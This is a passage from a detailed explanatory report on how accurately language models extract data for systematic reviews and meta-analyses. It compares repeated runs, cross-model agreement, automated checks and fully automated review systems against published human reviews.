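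**Corrupted scans.** Old papers often exist only as scanned images. If the software that converts them to text skips an empty cell, every value to its right moves one column to the left, and the six-month score may end up under "8 weeks". A faint decimal point can also disappear, turning 10.2 into 102. The intercropping researchers gave half marks to numbers that matched only after removing the decimal points. That may be a fair way to measure how well a model reads, but a meta-analysis that used 102 would include a value ten times too large.

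### How much better models, parsers and definitions help

Choosing between leading models makes little difference. In the test by Kosuri and colleagues, the three models' overall F1 scores differed by no more than about 0.05 on any of the four sets of studies. For outcome data, scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Many of the disagreements were not model errors, so the true accuracy was probably higher.

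Switching models may also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When Xie and colleagues switched their own system from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the share of extracted results that were completely right rose from 85% to 93%, but the share of available results that the system extracted correctly fell from 87% to 69%. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes.

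Giving a model more steps can help or hurt. Rereading the PDF fixed the errors in the IPSOS table, but in the intercropping test, direct prompts generally did better than a two-step process and a team of agents. In a close check of eight papers, the researchers found that the agents had produced eight records from a paper that contained only three, and 15 from a paper that contained only two. Errors in the agents' first draft could carry over into later steps.

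Document conversion has improved. *CLEAR* (2026) reports a test on 30 tables from medical papers, 24 of which had joined cells or headers that spanned several rows. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, often merged or split cells incorrectly. MinerU, a dedicated document parser, got only one table wrong, though even one error matters if that table contains the results.

Even when a paper is converted well, a model can still choose the wrong column for the review. Tan and D'Souza and the intercropping team both used versions of MinerU, and their models still mixed up results. In *CroissantMiner* (2026), replacing one parser with another changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about 0.01. But that test used dataset descriptions, where table layout probably matters less than it does for trial results.

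Defining each field precisely addresses the problem more directly. Kosuri and colleagues compared plain descriptions of each field with fuller instructions that included where to look, examples, and rules such as using the number of people analysed rather than the number enrolled. The fuller instructions improved the score in 40 of 51 comparisons. For one form about oral cancer tests, Claude's score rose from 0.25 to 0.72.

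The scores for outcome forms improved much less, rising by an average of 0.016 across 12 comparisons and falling in two of them. The plain descriptions came from the review's protocol, so the test doesn't show how models do without any definition. The researchers had also refined the fuller instructions on papers from the same reviews, so the results may overstate how much those instructions would help with a new review.

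Xie and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect. When they removed the explicit definition of each task, the F1 for complete results fell from 86.3% to 81.6%. The share of values with a valid link to the source hardly changed (95.7% before, 95.4% after), so it gave almost no sign that more of the results were wrong.

People seem to apply the definitions consistently. Two researchers used the five details to decide which results belonged to each of 405 combinations of study and target, and they agreed on 97% before discussing them. Only 195 of the 405 had a reported result, so a model that always supplied a number would have been wrong more than half the time.

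Some choices remain open even with a careful definition. In 11% of the disagreements that Kosuri and colleagues examined, the field had two defensible readings, and no rule determined which one to use in a trial with several arms. For example, if a trial tests two doses of ibuprofen, the protocol has to specify whether to extract results for the lower dose, the higher dose or both combined, because even a better model would otherwise have to guess.

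## Whether models can check their own work or each other's

Checking every value by hand uses up some of the time that a model saves, so several teams have tried to automate the check. Software can run the same model several times, compare its answers with a second model's, look up the quotation behind each value, test whether the numbers are possible, or attach a confidence label. Values that pass go straight into the analysis, and a person checks only the rest. This works if nearly all the errors are among the values left for the person, and if there are few enough of those to save time.

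### Running the same model five times

Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, tested repeated extraction on a 2006 review of how tightly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that helps control heart muscle contraction. They gave seven models an expert-written prompt and the 18 papers from the review that they could obtain, some from the 1980s. They ran every extraction five times through the models' ordinary web interfaces.

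The answer key had 39 results, each with seven fields: species, temperature, magnesium concentration, measurement method, protein preparation (such as isolated troponin or a whole muscle fibre), and K and Kd, two measures of binding strength.

| Model | Average of five runs | Worst and best run | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 94.1%, 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4% | 89.0%, 93.8% | 91.2% |
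| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 89.4%, 92.7% | 92.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.7% | 80.2%, 93.4% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 87.8% | 79.9%, 91.9% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 85.6% | 75.5%, 93.0% | 87.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.5% | 78.4%, 95.2% | 89.0% |

The last column counts a field as right if at least three of the five runs got it right. This majority vote helped the unstable models most. Kimi gained 6.5 percentage points over its average, while GPT-5.5 gained one and Gemini none. A single run can also mislead, since Kimi's best run alone would have made it look about as good as GPT-5.5.

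Across the models, K was right in 99.0% of cases and Kd in 99.8%, but the protein preparation in only 80.7%. The marking exaggerates this gap. The models returned an average of 1.9 to 3.6 extra results for every one in the answer key, and the researchers used K and Kd to decide which row to mark, so the marked row would nearly always have the right K and Kd. Accuracy for these two numbers was lower in another of the study's analyses, averaging 97.1% for the best three models and 93.0% for the other four, presumably because that analysis counted the rows the models had missed. A team doing a new review has no answer key, so it would have to pick the right row itself.

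On average, the models got 76.4% of values right in all five runs and 4.4% wrong in all five. The other 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. If a team had a person check every value that changed between runs, that person would check about a fifth of the table. Up to about 5% of the remaining values would still be wrong (4.4 out of 80.8). The share could be lower, because a model that is wrong in all five runs may give different wrong answers, and those values would also be checked.

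Disagreement between runs is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. Romanov and colleagues also asked the models 23 yes-or-no questions about each of ten papers on brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory. When all five runs gave the same answer, it matched the human reviewers' answer 93.2% of the time. The figure fell to 65.0% when the runs split four to one and 55.2%, little better than chance, when they split three to two. These figures exclude the 20.9% of questions on which the two reviewers disagreed, which probably include many of the hardest.

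Comparing the models' extractions with the 2006 table also revealed errors in the table. Nearly all the models' extractions differed from it in the same places. The researchers checked these and found a wrong factor for converting Kd to K, a temperature of 25°C that should have been "room temperature", and magnesium concentrations attached to the wrong results. They corrected the table before scoring the models. This is an easy way to audit human data, though it can't find a mistake that the models repeat.

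A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered each question in a hard science exam 50 times. For 77% of the questions, at least four-fifths of its answers were the same, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. The exam questions are much harder than copying a number from a table, so the 48% does not apply to data extraction. But the cause of the errors does, because a model that misunderstands something may misunderstand it every time.

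### Two models on the same papers

A different model may not share the misunderstanding. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* tested this with GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were leading models in early 2024 but are long out of date. Each model extracted 23 items from each of 17 trial reports. They gave the same answer for 342 of the 391 values (87%), and 94% of those answers were right. On the 49 values where they disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%, so those values were well worth checking by hand.

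But 6% of 342 is about 20 wrong values that nobody would have checked. GPT-4-turbo made about 50 errors in total, so comparing its answers with Claude's would have missed about two in five of them.

The researchers also showed each model the other's answer and asked for a critique. This resolved 25 of the 49 disagreements and raised accuracy to 76%. It saves work, but when the models agree on a wrong answer, there is no longer a disagreement to alert a human checker.

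In a study published in April 2026, Vivekanantha and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on eight papers about repeat knee ligament surgery. A trainee surgeon graded each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The grading was strict. For example, a mean given without its range counted as only partially correct.

| | Fields | GPT-5.2 fully correct | Gemini 3 Pro fully correct |
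|---|---|---|---|
| Both models got the same grade | 358 | 315 (88%) | 315 (88%) |
| The models got different grades | 26 | 13 (50%) | 11 (42%) |

The team counted 342 fields in which the models gave the same correct or partially correct response, which puts accuracy at 92% for agreed values. In another 15 fields, both models were incorrect, though not necessarily in the same way. If they made the same mistake in all 15, accuracy for agreed values falls to 88%.

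According to the abstract, at least one model was fully correct in 365 of the 384 fields (95.1%), but the counts in the paper's table add up to 339 (88.3%). Neither model was fully correct in the other 45 fields, and the two got the same grade in 43 of those. Most of these shared failures were omissions of minor details, but a person who checked only the fields where the models disagreed could have missed nearly all of them.

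Agreement has worked much better on simpler items. Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, asked eight small open-weight models how many people had been randomised in each of 1,020 rheumatology trials, using only the abstracts. They then tested different groups of models and rules for accepting an answer. When four of five models had to give the same number, the typical group produced an answer for 89.9% of the abstracts, and 99.2% of those answers were right. The human data, from two reviewers and an adjudicator, were right for 98.3%. Weaker models did little harm, because groups that included them simply agreed less often.

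Sample size is close to the best case for this method. An abstract usually contains few numbers that could be the number randomised, and it has no tables or footnotes to misread. The accuracy may also be slightly too high, because a person rechecked the human data only where at least four models agreed on a different answer.

Models disagree more often on data fields that are harder to extract, which leaves more for people to check. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), three models from different companies, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted data from 150 papers that evaluated AI systems. All three agreed on a paper's subject area 77% of the time, but on the main AI model it tested only 53% of the time. A team that required all three to agree would have had to check the main AI model for nearly half the papers.

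### How often two models are wrong together

The number of errors that slip past a second model depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0. If two equally accurate models always fail on the same values, it is 1. For two models that each get 5% of values wrong:

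independent errors: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

correlation of 0.3: 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.01675, or about 1.7%

If each model makes 50 errors in a table of 1,000 values, both would be wrong on about 17 of the same values, a third of each model's errors. Only two or three would be expected if their errors were independent. If the models give the same wrong answer each time, a person who checks only their disagreements will see none of those 17 errors.

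The overlap in errors was larger in the knee-surgery test. Counting only answers graded incorrect, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 6.5% of fields and Gemini 3 Pro in 5.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in one or two of the 384 fields, but both were wrong in 15, a correlation of about 0.6. For GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the correlation works out to about 0.5. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the overlap, since they can cause two correct models to be marked wrong on the same field.

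Models make some of the same errors because of the papers they read. In the sleep trial, if PDF conversion drops the footnote about standard errors, every model may mistake the standard error of 0.7 for a standard deviation. A vague field definition can also mislead every model. All the models had trouble with one of the troponin papers, scoring between 60% and 83%. On two others, though, a second model would have helped a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one and Kimi scored 94.3%, while on the other Gemini scored 17.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

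Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. As models improve, a second model may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

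Choosing a second model from another family may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, inferring the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of inferring judgements, that share rose slightly. Choosing a second model that makes fewer errors may help more than choosing one from a different family.

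Using more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer did not always win the vote. On the organoid papers, by contrast, a vote of five different models matched the reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for five runs of one model.

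Comparing models' answers cannot reveal a misreading that all the models share, because their answers will still agree. A person or program has to check the extracted data against the paper to find such an error.

### Asking a model to find the errors

Reviewers can also ask a model to check a finished table against the papers. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested this in autumn 2024 for *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*. They planted errors in a table of data from ten documents on planning and health, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the table with the documents. It found 2 of the 39 errors: one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random sentences. It missed all seven wrong policy objectives and the swapped rows and columns. For two of the random sentences, it gave page numbers where they supposedly appeared in the documents.

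The model also raised many false alarms. It suggested 53 changes to the original table, in which a second person had found no significant errors, and a reviewer thought only 12 of the changes might be useful. The task was difficult because the model had to check five documents at a time with a single prompt. Checking one value against one page would be much easier.

A newer test, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), used research manuscripts instead of extraction tables. Two older open-weight models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, reviewed manuscripts containing 145 known errors. They found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. Neither model found any of the reversed trends under the ordinary prompt, which is worrying because swapping two arms of a trial produces that kind of error.

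All three models in these tests are now well behind the best, which would probably have higher detection rates in late 2026. Some researchers already use newer models as checkers. *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, used Claude Opus 4.8 to check extraction decisions against the papers, but its author also verified them personally. Using a model as an extra check is much less risky than using it in place of a person.

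Asking a model to criticise its own answer can make the answer worse. In the sepsis test by Oami and colleagues, this prompt increased errors in outcome data from 77 to 91 for GPT-4o and from 31 to 47 for Claude 3 Sonnet in the first session, mostly because more values went missing. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro improved. Having a model reread the PDF, which fixed the IPSOS table, makes it more likely to find something it missed the first time.

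### Quotations, range checks and confidence labels

*GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using generative AI in reviews, recommends asking for a quotation or page number with every value so that people can trace it. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) used software to look up the quotations for 5.4 million records about plants and animals. It found that 90.12% matched the source text exactly, though an exact match doesn't prove that the value is right.

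A failed match doesn't prove that the model made something up, either. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), software could not find a close match for 7.7% of quotations. When the researchers left out text describing tables and figures, the share fell to 1.4%. Most outcome data in trial reports come from tables, so reviewers would probably see many false alarms on the values that matter most.

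Stricter rules catch more errors but also remove correct data. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) describes a check that kept a wrong value of 65 g because the quoted sentence contained "65 g". A stricter version with rules for individual fields removed that value, but across all the test records it deleted 61 values, of which 53 were correct and 8 were wrong.

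Models can extract accurate values but put them in the wrong field. For *TASCopilot* (2026), an assistant for neutron-scattering research, a person reviewed 60 extracted facts with their quotations. No value was wrong, but two were in the wrong field.

Software can run range and arithmetic checks without relying on a model's reading of the paper. It can test whether a group has more deaths than people, whether a percentage matches its count, or whether a mean lies outside the scale. These checks can catch some errors that all the models share. In the sleep trial, a standard deviation of 0.7 on a 28-point scale would stand out beside values of around 5 in other trials. But the hospital deaths in SELECT2 would pass, because 42 out of 178 is 23.6%.

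Some errors don't contradict anything else in the record. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a model drafted the records and the researchers compared them with the papers. They changed at least one field in 31 of 68 records. In one recurring error, the model accepted a paper's description of its data as "real-world" instead of applying the review's definition. A quotation check would confirm that the paper used those words, and a second model could easily make the same mistake.

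Confidence labels are meant to combine such evidence in one rating. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, some of whose authors work for the AI company HopeAI, describes a system that labels each value by how consistent it stays over three rounds of correction. In a test on 30 cancer trials, the system extracted 804 results. A result counted as correct only if it matched the trial's paper exactly, including the confidence interval.

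| Confidence label | Results | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 71 (9.6%) |
| Medium | 29 | 17 (59%) |
| Low | 34 | 26 (76%) |

Reviewing the 63 results labelled medium or low confidence would be worthwhile, since 43 of them were wrong. But 71 of the 114 errors (62%) were labelled high confidence. The researchers traced 50 of those to poor-quality figures or to reports with conflicting versions of the data, which the system can flag for a person to check. Checking the flagged sources as well would leave 21 errors. How much work this approach would save depends on how many correct values come from the same kinds of source, because a person would have to check those too.

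Asking a model how sure it is may work no better than counting how often it repeats an answer. Ding compared the two on 50 exam questions and found no clear advantage for GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence, which was only weakly related to whether its answers were right.

### What gets past each check

The sleep trial shows how the checks differ.

| Automatic check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
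|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The six-month score, entered in two runs out of five | The six-month score, entered every time |
| A second model | A mistake that only one model makes | 0.7 as the standard deviation, when both models received text without the footnote |
| A model reviewing the table | An obviously unrelated entry | Swapped arms or columns |
| Source quotation | An invented number of clinics | The six-month score, quoted accurately |
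| Range and arithmetic checks | 0.7 as the standard deviation | Swapped arms with plausible scores |
| Confidence label | A value that changed during correction | A value that was wrong from the start and never changed |

Combining the checks helps, because an error that passes one may fail another. A standard deviation wrongly entered as 0.7 could pass repeated runs, a second model and a quotation check, but a range check should catch it. The six-month score is harder to catch, because if the prompt doesn't specify eight weeks, several models may extract it in every run, with a genuine quotation, a plausible number and high confidence. With no disagreement to resolve, the person assigned to settle disputes would never see the value.

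## Fully automated reviews compared with published ones

Automatic checks miss some errors, so a review that nobody checks will contain some. Supporters of full automation can accept this and still argue that a human check isn't worth the trouble. Their argument has three premises:

- Models make fewer errors than the people they replace.
- The remaining errors seldom change a review's conclusions.
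- Slow reviews do harm of their own, because doctors and officials have to act on old evidence in the meantime.

A human checker could also replace correct values with wrong ones. *meta-pipe* describes a pipeline where people make decisions at five points, but does not establish whether their involvement makes the results more or less accurate.

Tests on single values can't settle whether human checking is needed, because a review's conclusion also depends on which studies the system finds and how it pools them. Several teams have therefore compared whole automated reviews, or large parts of them, with published ones.

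### otto-SR and its human competitors

The boldest claims are about otto-SR, which Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues built to screen papers, extract data and rate the risk of bias. According to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs, GPT-4.1 screens the papers and o3-mini-high extracts the data. All three are now well behind the best models.

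In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao's team reports that otto-SR was right on 93.1% of 4,495 values from 495 studies in seven reviews, compared with 79.7% for the human comparators. In a separate screening test on five reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies and the humans found 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant papers.

The people were graduate-level researchers. Their error rate of 20.3% is close to the rate for people working alone in the 2019 trial of extraction methods (19% to 21%) and higher than the rate for pairs (15% to 17%). But Cao's team describes the comparison as one with "traditional dual human workflows", in which two people do each task. The two tests used different papers, so the gap doesn't prove that otto-SR was compared with weak reviewers. A Cochrane team might still do better, because its members may know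 the subject well and must pilot their extraction form. But if otto-SR did as well on the 2019 trial's papers, its error rate of 6.9% would be lower than even the pairs' rate.

The reference standard for extraction was the original reviews' data after blinded adjudication, which can still miss errors that otto-SR and the original reviewers both made. The screening test used the original reviewers' final decisions as its standard without adjudication, so a system that found a study they had overlooked would get a lower score for it.

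*meta-pipe* also raises the concern that otto-SR's evaluation used a language model as a judge. The judge could have raised the score by being too generous about wording or units, or lowered it by being too strict. But otto-SR led by 13.4 percentage points, and the scoring would have to favour otto-SR, on balance, on about one value in seven to erase that lead. The claim that otto-SR made fewer errors than these researchers is therefore fairly secure.

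An error rate of 6.9% on 4,495 values means about 310 were wrong, or roughly five for every eight studies. The accuracy figure doesn't measure how many of these errors would matter in a meta-analysis.

Outsiders have had little chance to check these results. A librarian's UBC Wiki page, *Otto-SR*, lists the system as unreleased in 2026. The librarian had spoken to the developers but could not assess the system without access.

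### Who checked the 12 Cochrane reviews

Cao's team also used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses in all 12 reviews from one Cochrane issue. According to the first abstract, from June 2025, this took two days and was equivalent to about 12 work-years of human effort (reprinted in Price, 2025, *Research Article (preprint)*). *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) points out that this estimate assumes one year of work per review. The abstract concludes that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance".

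The revised abstract contains neither "autonomously" nor "superhuman". It also reports that two people reviewed every discrepancy and that the meta-analyses used otto-SR's output only after two people had verified it. Cao's conference abstract from May 2026, which has the same title, kept "superhuman performance" but dropped "autonomously" and did not mention the verification.

The first abstract may have left out a human check that had already taken place, or the team may have added one later. Either way, the pooled results in the revision are evidence for a model working with human verifiers, and they can't show what would have happened without them. To find out, the team could pool the data both before and after the human review and report how often the answer changed.

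The 12 reviews provide good evidence about finding studies. otto-SR identified 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25), which is consistent with nine reviews losing no studies and three losing at least one. With the verified data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result. The extra studies could easily account for these changes, so the changes are weak evidence of how often extraction errors alter a conclusion.

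### How a tolerance can hide a changed conclusion

AutoSynthesis automates more of the review than otto-SR, taking a question in plain English and producing a finished report. In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) ran it in July 2026 with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find out whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than messages written by people. The system wrote a protocol, searched five databases, read the papers and extracted the results. Another agent checked the results against the source before the system pooled them. The run took about half an hour and cost around $1.50.

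The researchers compared the result with a meta-analysis Hölbling and colleagues published in 2025. Both express the effect as Hedges' g, a standardised mean difference corrected for small samples. A positive value means the language models were more persuasive.

| | Published meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled g | 0.020 | 0.143 |
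| 95% interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| P value | 0.530 | Below 0.001 |

The published meta-analysis found no clear difference in persuasiveness between models and people, whereas AutoSynthesis found strong statistical evidence that models were more persuasive than people. Taherinezhad and colleagues nevertheless describe the two conclusions as "broadly similar", because the estimates differ by 0.123 and the team accepts any difference up to 0.20. They took this tolerance from a study that used it to compare reanalyses in the social and behavioural sciences.

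A tolerance of ±0.20 around the published estimate of 0.020 runs from −0.18 to 0.22, so AutoSynthesis could have found either people or models more persuasive and still counted as agreeing. A program that printed "0" without reading any papers would also have passed. It would have been 0.020 from the published estimate, about six times closer than AutoSynthesis.

In the sleep trial, the standard deviation was about 4.75 points, so a tolerance of 0.20 would allow the pooled difference to be off by nearly a point in either direction. An error that large would hardly matter if the course improved scores by five points, but it could change the conclusion if the published improvement were half a point.

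The researchers also argue that the two confidence intervals largely overlap. The overlap runs from 0.059 to 0.093, which is about a quarter of the published interval and a fifth of the AutoSynthesis interval. Each pooled estimate lies outside the other's interval.

A useful tolerance must be smaller than the difference that would change a decision, and testers should choose it before they see the results. They can also ask whether a guideline panel would reach the same conclusion from both estimates. A panel considering whether language models are more persuasive than people probably would not.

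Extraction errors may not be the main reason for the difference. The two meta-analyses share five studies. AutoSynthesis missed one of the published review's other studies in its search and could not obtain the PDF of another. Of the three studies it added, one came out after the published review's search and another was a preprint on a site that the reviewers had not searched. The third measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them, and the published review's lead author judged it irrelevant. The model was prompted to include papers unless there was clear evidence against them, which may have contributed to that mistake.

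No single study explains the gap, though, because the pooled estimate stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16 when the researchers removed one study at a time. Individual results also differed between the two meta-analyses. The seven effect sizes that the researchers could match had a correlation of 0.69, so one set accounts for only about half the variation in the other. Running AutoSynthesis on exactly the seven original studies would separate errors in extraction and calculation from differences in study selection.

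Missing statistics could also have influenced the result. AutoSynthesis judged 19 papers eligible but used only eight, mostly because it could not get usable statistics from the rest. If papers with null results are less likely to report full statistics, leaving them out would push the estimate upwards. The human reviewers also had to leave out papers without usable data, but they could write to the authors or read a number off a graph.

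The published result may be the wrong one. AutoSynthesis included a newer study, and language models may have become more persuasive since the human reviewers ran their search. According to the GRADE Working Group's *Is Your "Gold Standard" Truly Gold?* (2026), Lesley Uttley and colleagues drew on 485 articles to identify 67 problems that can make systematic reviews less reliable. But if the published estimate is unreliable, closeness to it can't show that AutoSynthesis is accurate, and someone would have to go back to the papers to find out.

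One benchmark also can't show how often automated reviews reach a different conclusion. Two of the researchers who tested AutoSynthesis had also helped write the published meta-analysis. *MetaSyn* (Xie and Ai, 2026) provides a much larger test set for finding and selecting studies. It includes 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals, with their research questions, selection criteria and included studies. Xie and Ai mixed the eligible studies with similar papers that did not qualify, tested several models and methods, and concluded that existing systems are "far from perfect".

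### The right direction but the wrong size

The intercropping study, *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (September 2026), repeated the extraction stage of a 2015 meta-analysis. All six models worked from the same 90 papers, so the study tests more directly whether extraction errors change a conclusion.

The original reviewers asked whether growing two crops together saves more land when the crops grow at different times. They measured the separation in time from 0 (the growing periods overlap completely) to 1 (no overlap) and fitted a regression to find how much the land-use ratio rises with separation. For the 90 papers, the human data give a slope of 0.290, with an interval from 0.166 to 0.413. Two crops that never overlap would therefore have a ratio 0.29 higher than two that overlap completely, equivalent to saving another 29% of the land area.

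The six slopes from the direct prompt were all positive, and five were statistically significant, but most were too steep. The closest estimate, 0.295 from Qwen3.6-27B, was almost exactly right, but its interval included zero, so a reader of that automated review would have seen no clear effect.

The human estimate is also less stable than its interval might suggest. The full set of 100 papers gives a slope of about 0.211, but the researchers excluded ten papers whose files they could not reliably match to the original records, which raised the slope by more than a third. Missing studies can therefore affect an estimate as much as a model's extraction errors.

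The models also failed to produce usable tables for many papers. With the direct prompt, Qwen3.6-27B produced them for only 48 of the 90 papers, and Qwen3.6-35B for 86. Some requests failed or ran past a three-minute limit. The researchers generally counted missing tables as omissions, which lowered the F1 scores. The scores therefore understate how well the models read, but they are a fair test of full automation, because a paper that produces no output is missing from the analysis.

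The direct prompt scored higher than the two-step process and the team of agents for all six models. Among only the papers for which all three methods had produced data, the direct prompt still scored highest for four of the six models.

The automated analysis also had some human help. To fit the regression, the researchers matched each extracted record to one in the human table and used the human grouping of records into experiments. An unaided system would have to group the records itself and would have no human table for identifying surplus ones.

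The researchers recommend using the models to explore a relationship, but not to replace data extracted by people when the size of an effect matters. A team deciding whether a topic deserves a full review may need only the direction of an effect, but a farmer comparing the land saved with the cost of planting twice needs to know its size, as does a guideline panel weighing a drug's benefit against its side effects.

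All six models were open-weight, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. The researchers chose them partly because they did not want to share unpublished work with commercial AI companies. Better models might estimate the slope more accurately, but the test gives no reason to assume their remaining errors would cancel out.

### From extracted data to a finished report

MetaRigor, which Xie and colleagues described in November 2026, has more safeguards than the other systems. A researcher first confirms the protocol. Two different models screen each paper independently, and a third settles disagreements about full texts. The system then gathers all the reports of a trial into one packet and extracts their results before selecting the one that matches the protocol. Ordinary software does the calculations and checks that each cited passage exists. If the sources conflict, or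 the model can't identify a single right result, the system leaves the item unresolved.

About one in seven of the results MetaRigor extracted contained an error. Its F1 score was 86.3%. Codex CLI, a general-purpose agent program from OpenAI, scored 84.6% on the same task.

Another review system, Manalyzer, found only 32% of the available results, although more than 98% of those it returned were right. Its low error rate is misleading because an unchecked review based on its output would miss about two-thirds of the evidence.

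Xie and colleagues then tested four systems on seven published reviews, running each system from extraction to a finished manuscript. They checked each system's data, bias ratings, certainty ratings and text against a reference set of 2,133 facts and counted how many it got right.

| System | Facts reported | Correct | Share of reported facts that were correct | Share of reference facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
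| MetaRigor | 1,864 | 1,539 | 83% | 72% |
| Codex CLI | 1,764 | 1,310 | 74% | 61% |
| OpenHands CLI | 1,610 | 970 | 60% | 45% |
| meta-pipe | 1,235 | 814 | 66% | 38% |

MetaRigor's F1 for the whole package was 77.0%. It reported 325 incorrect facts, an average of 46 per review. Not all were wrong numbers, because the package also includes judgements on which competent people can disagree. In the separate tests of each stage, MetaRigor matched the reference on 62.5% of overall bias ratings and lowered the certainty rating by the right number of levels 55% of the time. The 86.3% and 77.0% scores cover different things, so the fall between them doesn't measure how much errors grew along the way.

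The end-to-end test was easier than a real review in one respect, because it began with extraction, after the studies had already been found. When Xie and colleagues tested the search separately, MetaRigor found 88% of the studies. A complete run would probably score below 77.0%, because later stages cannot recover studies that the search missed.

Some of the errors reached the final report, including the hospital deaths that OpenHands CLI entered for SELECT2. For another stroke trial, meta-pipe recorded 58 people with severe disability or death in the treatment group when the correct number was 36. The wrong count, 61% too high, went into the statistical calculations and then into the manuscript. A reader would have seen a properly calculated result with no sign of the error.

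*meta-pipe* reports no validation data. It warns that the system can mix up tables and populations, and that it can't reliably read figures, supplementary files or complex tables that run over several pages. During extraction, a person reviews only the items that the system flags, partly on the basis of confidence scores. These scores haven't been calibrated, so data from the wrong population could easily get a high one.

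According to the same paper, ten stages that are each 95% accurate would leave only 60% of results correct if errors were independent and nobody fixed them. The paper gives three reasons why this is too pessimistic: people correct some errors at the decision points, the statistical software doesn't misread papers, and some mistakes don't affect later stages. This correction is reasonable for meta-pipe as designed, but a fully automated version would lose the human decisions, and a test without them would understate how well the system can work with them.

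The available tests only weakly support the claim that the remaining errors seldom change conclusions. AutoSynthesis reached a different conclusion in its one published comparison, the intercropping models usually got the direction of the effect right but its size wrong, and Cao's team pooled the otto-SR data only after people had verified them. Human extraction errors change whether the result is statistically significant in perhaps a few per cent of meta-analyses. Nobody has measured this rate for unchecked model output across a large set of reviews. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, so the rate for the best current system could be much lower than these results suggest.

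### What speed is worth

The harm from slow reviews is easier to establish. *srBERT* cites an average of 67.3 weeks between registering a protocol and publishing the review, although the Cochrane Handbook recommends running the last search within six months before publication. In intercropping research, a meta-analysis of 50 to 150 studies can take two to three years of a PhD.

Missing evidence may matter more than extraction errors. Statistical significance changed in three of the 12 Cochrane reviews when Cao's team reproduced and updated them. It changed in 19 of the 288 meta-analyses (6.6%) that Xu and colleagues recalculated after correcting human extraction errors in side-effect data. The comparison is rough, since three of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%, and the reviews covered different subjects. But if the difference is real, an old review may be more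 likely to mislead a guideline panel than a new one with a few wrong numbers.

This is a strong argument for using models in reviews. Whether it also justifies dropping the human check depends on how much of the delay the check causes. *meta-pipe* cites an estimate of about 1,100 person-hours for a traditional review. If a person needs two hours to check the outcome data from one trial, checking 20 trials takes 40 hours, or about 4% of the total. A team that kept the check and automated most of the other work would still save most of those hours.

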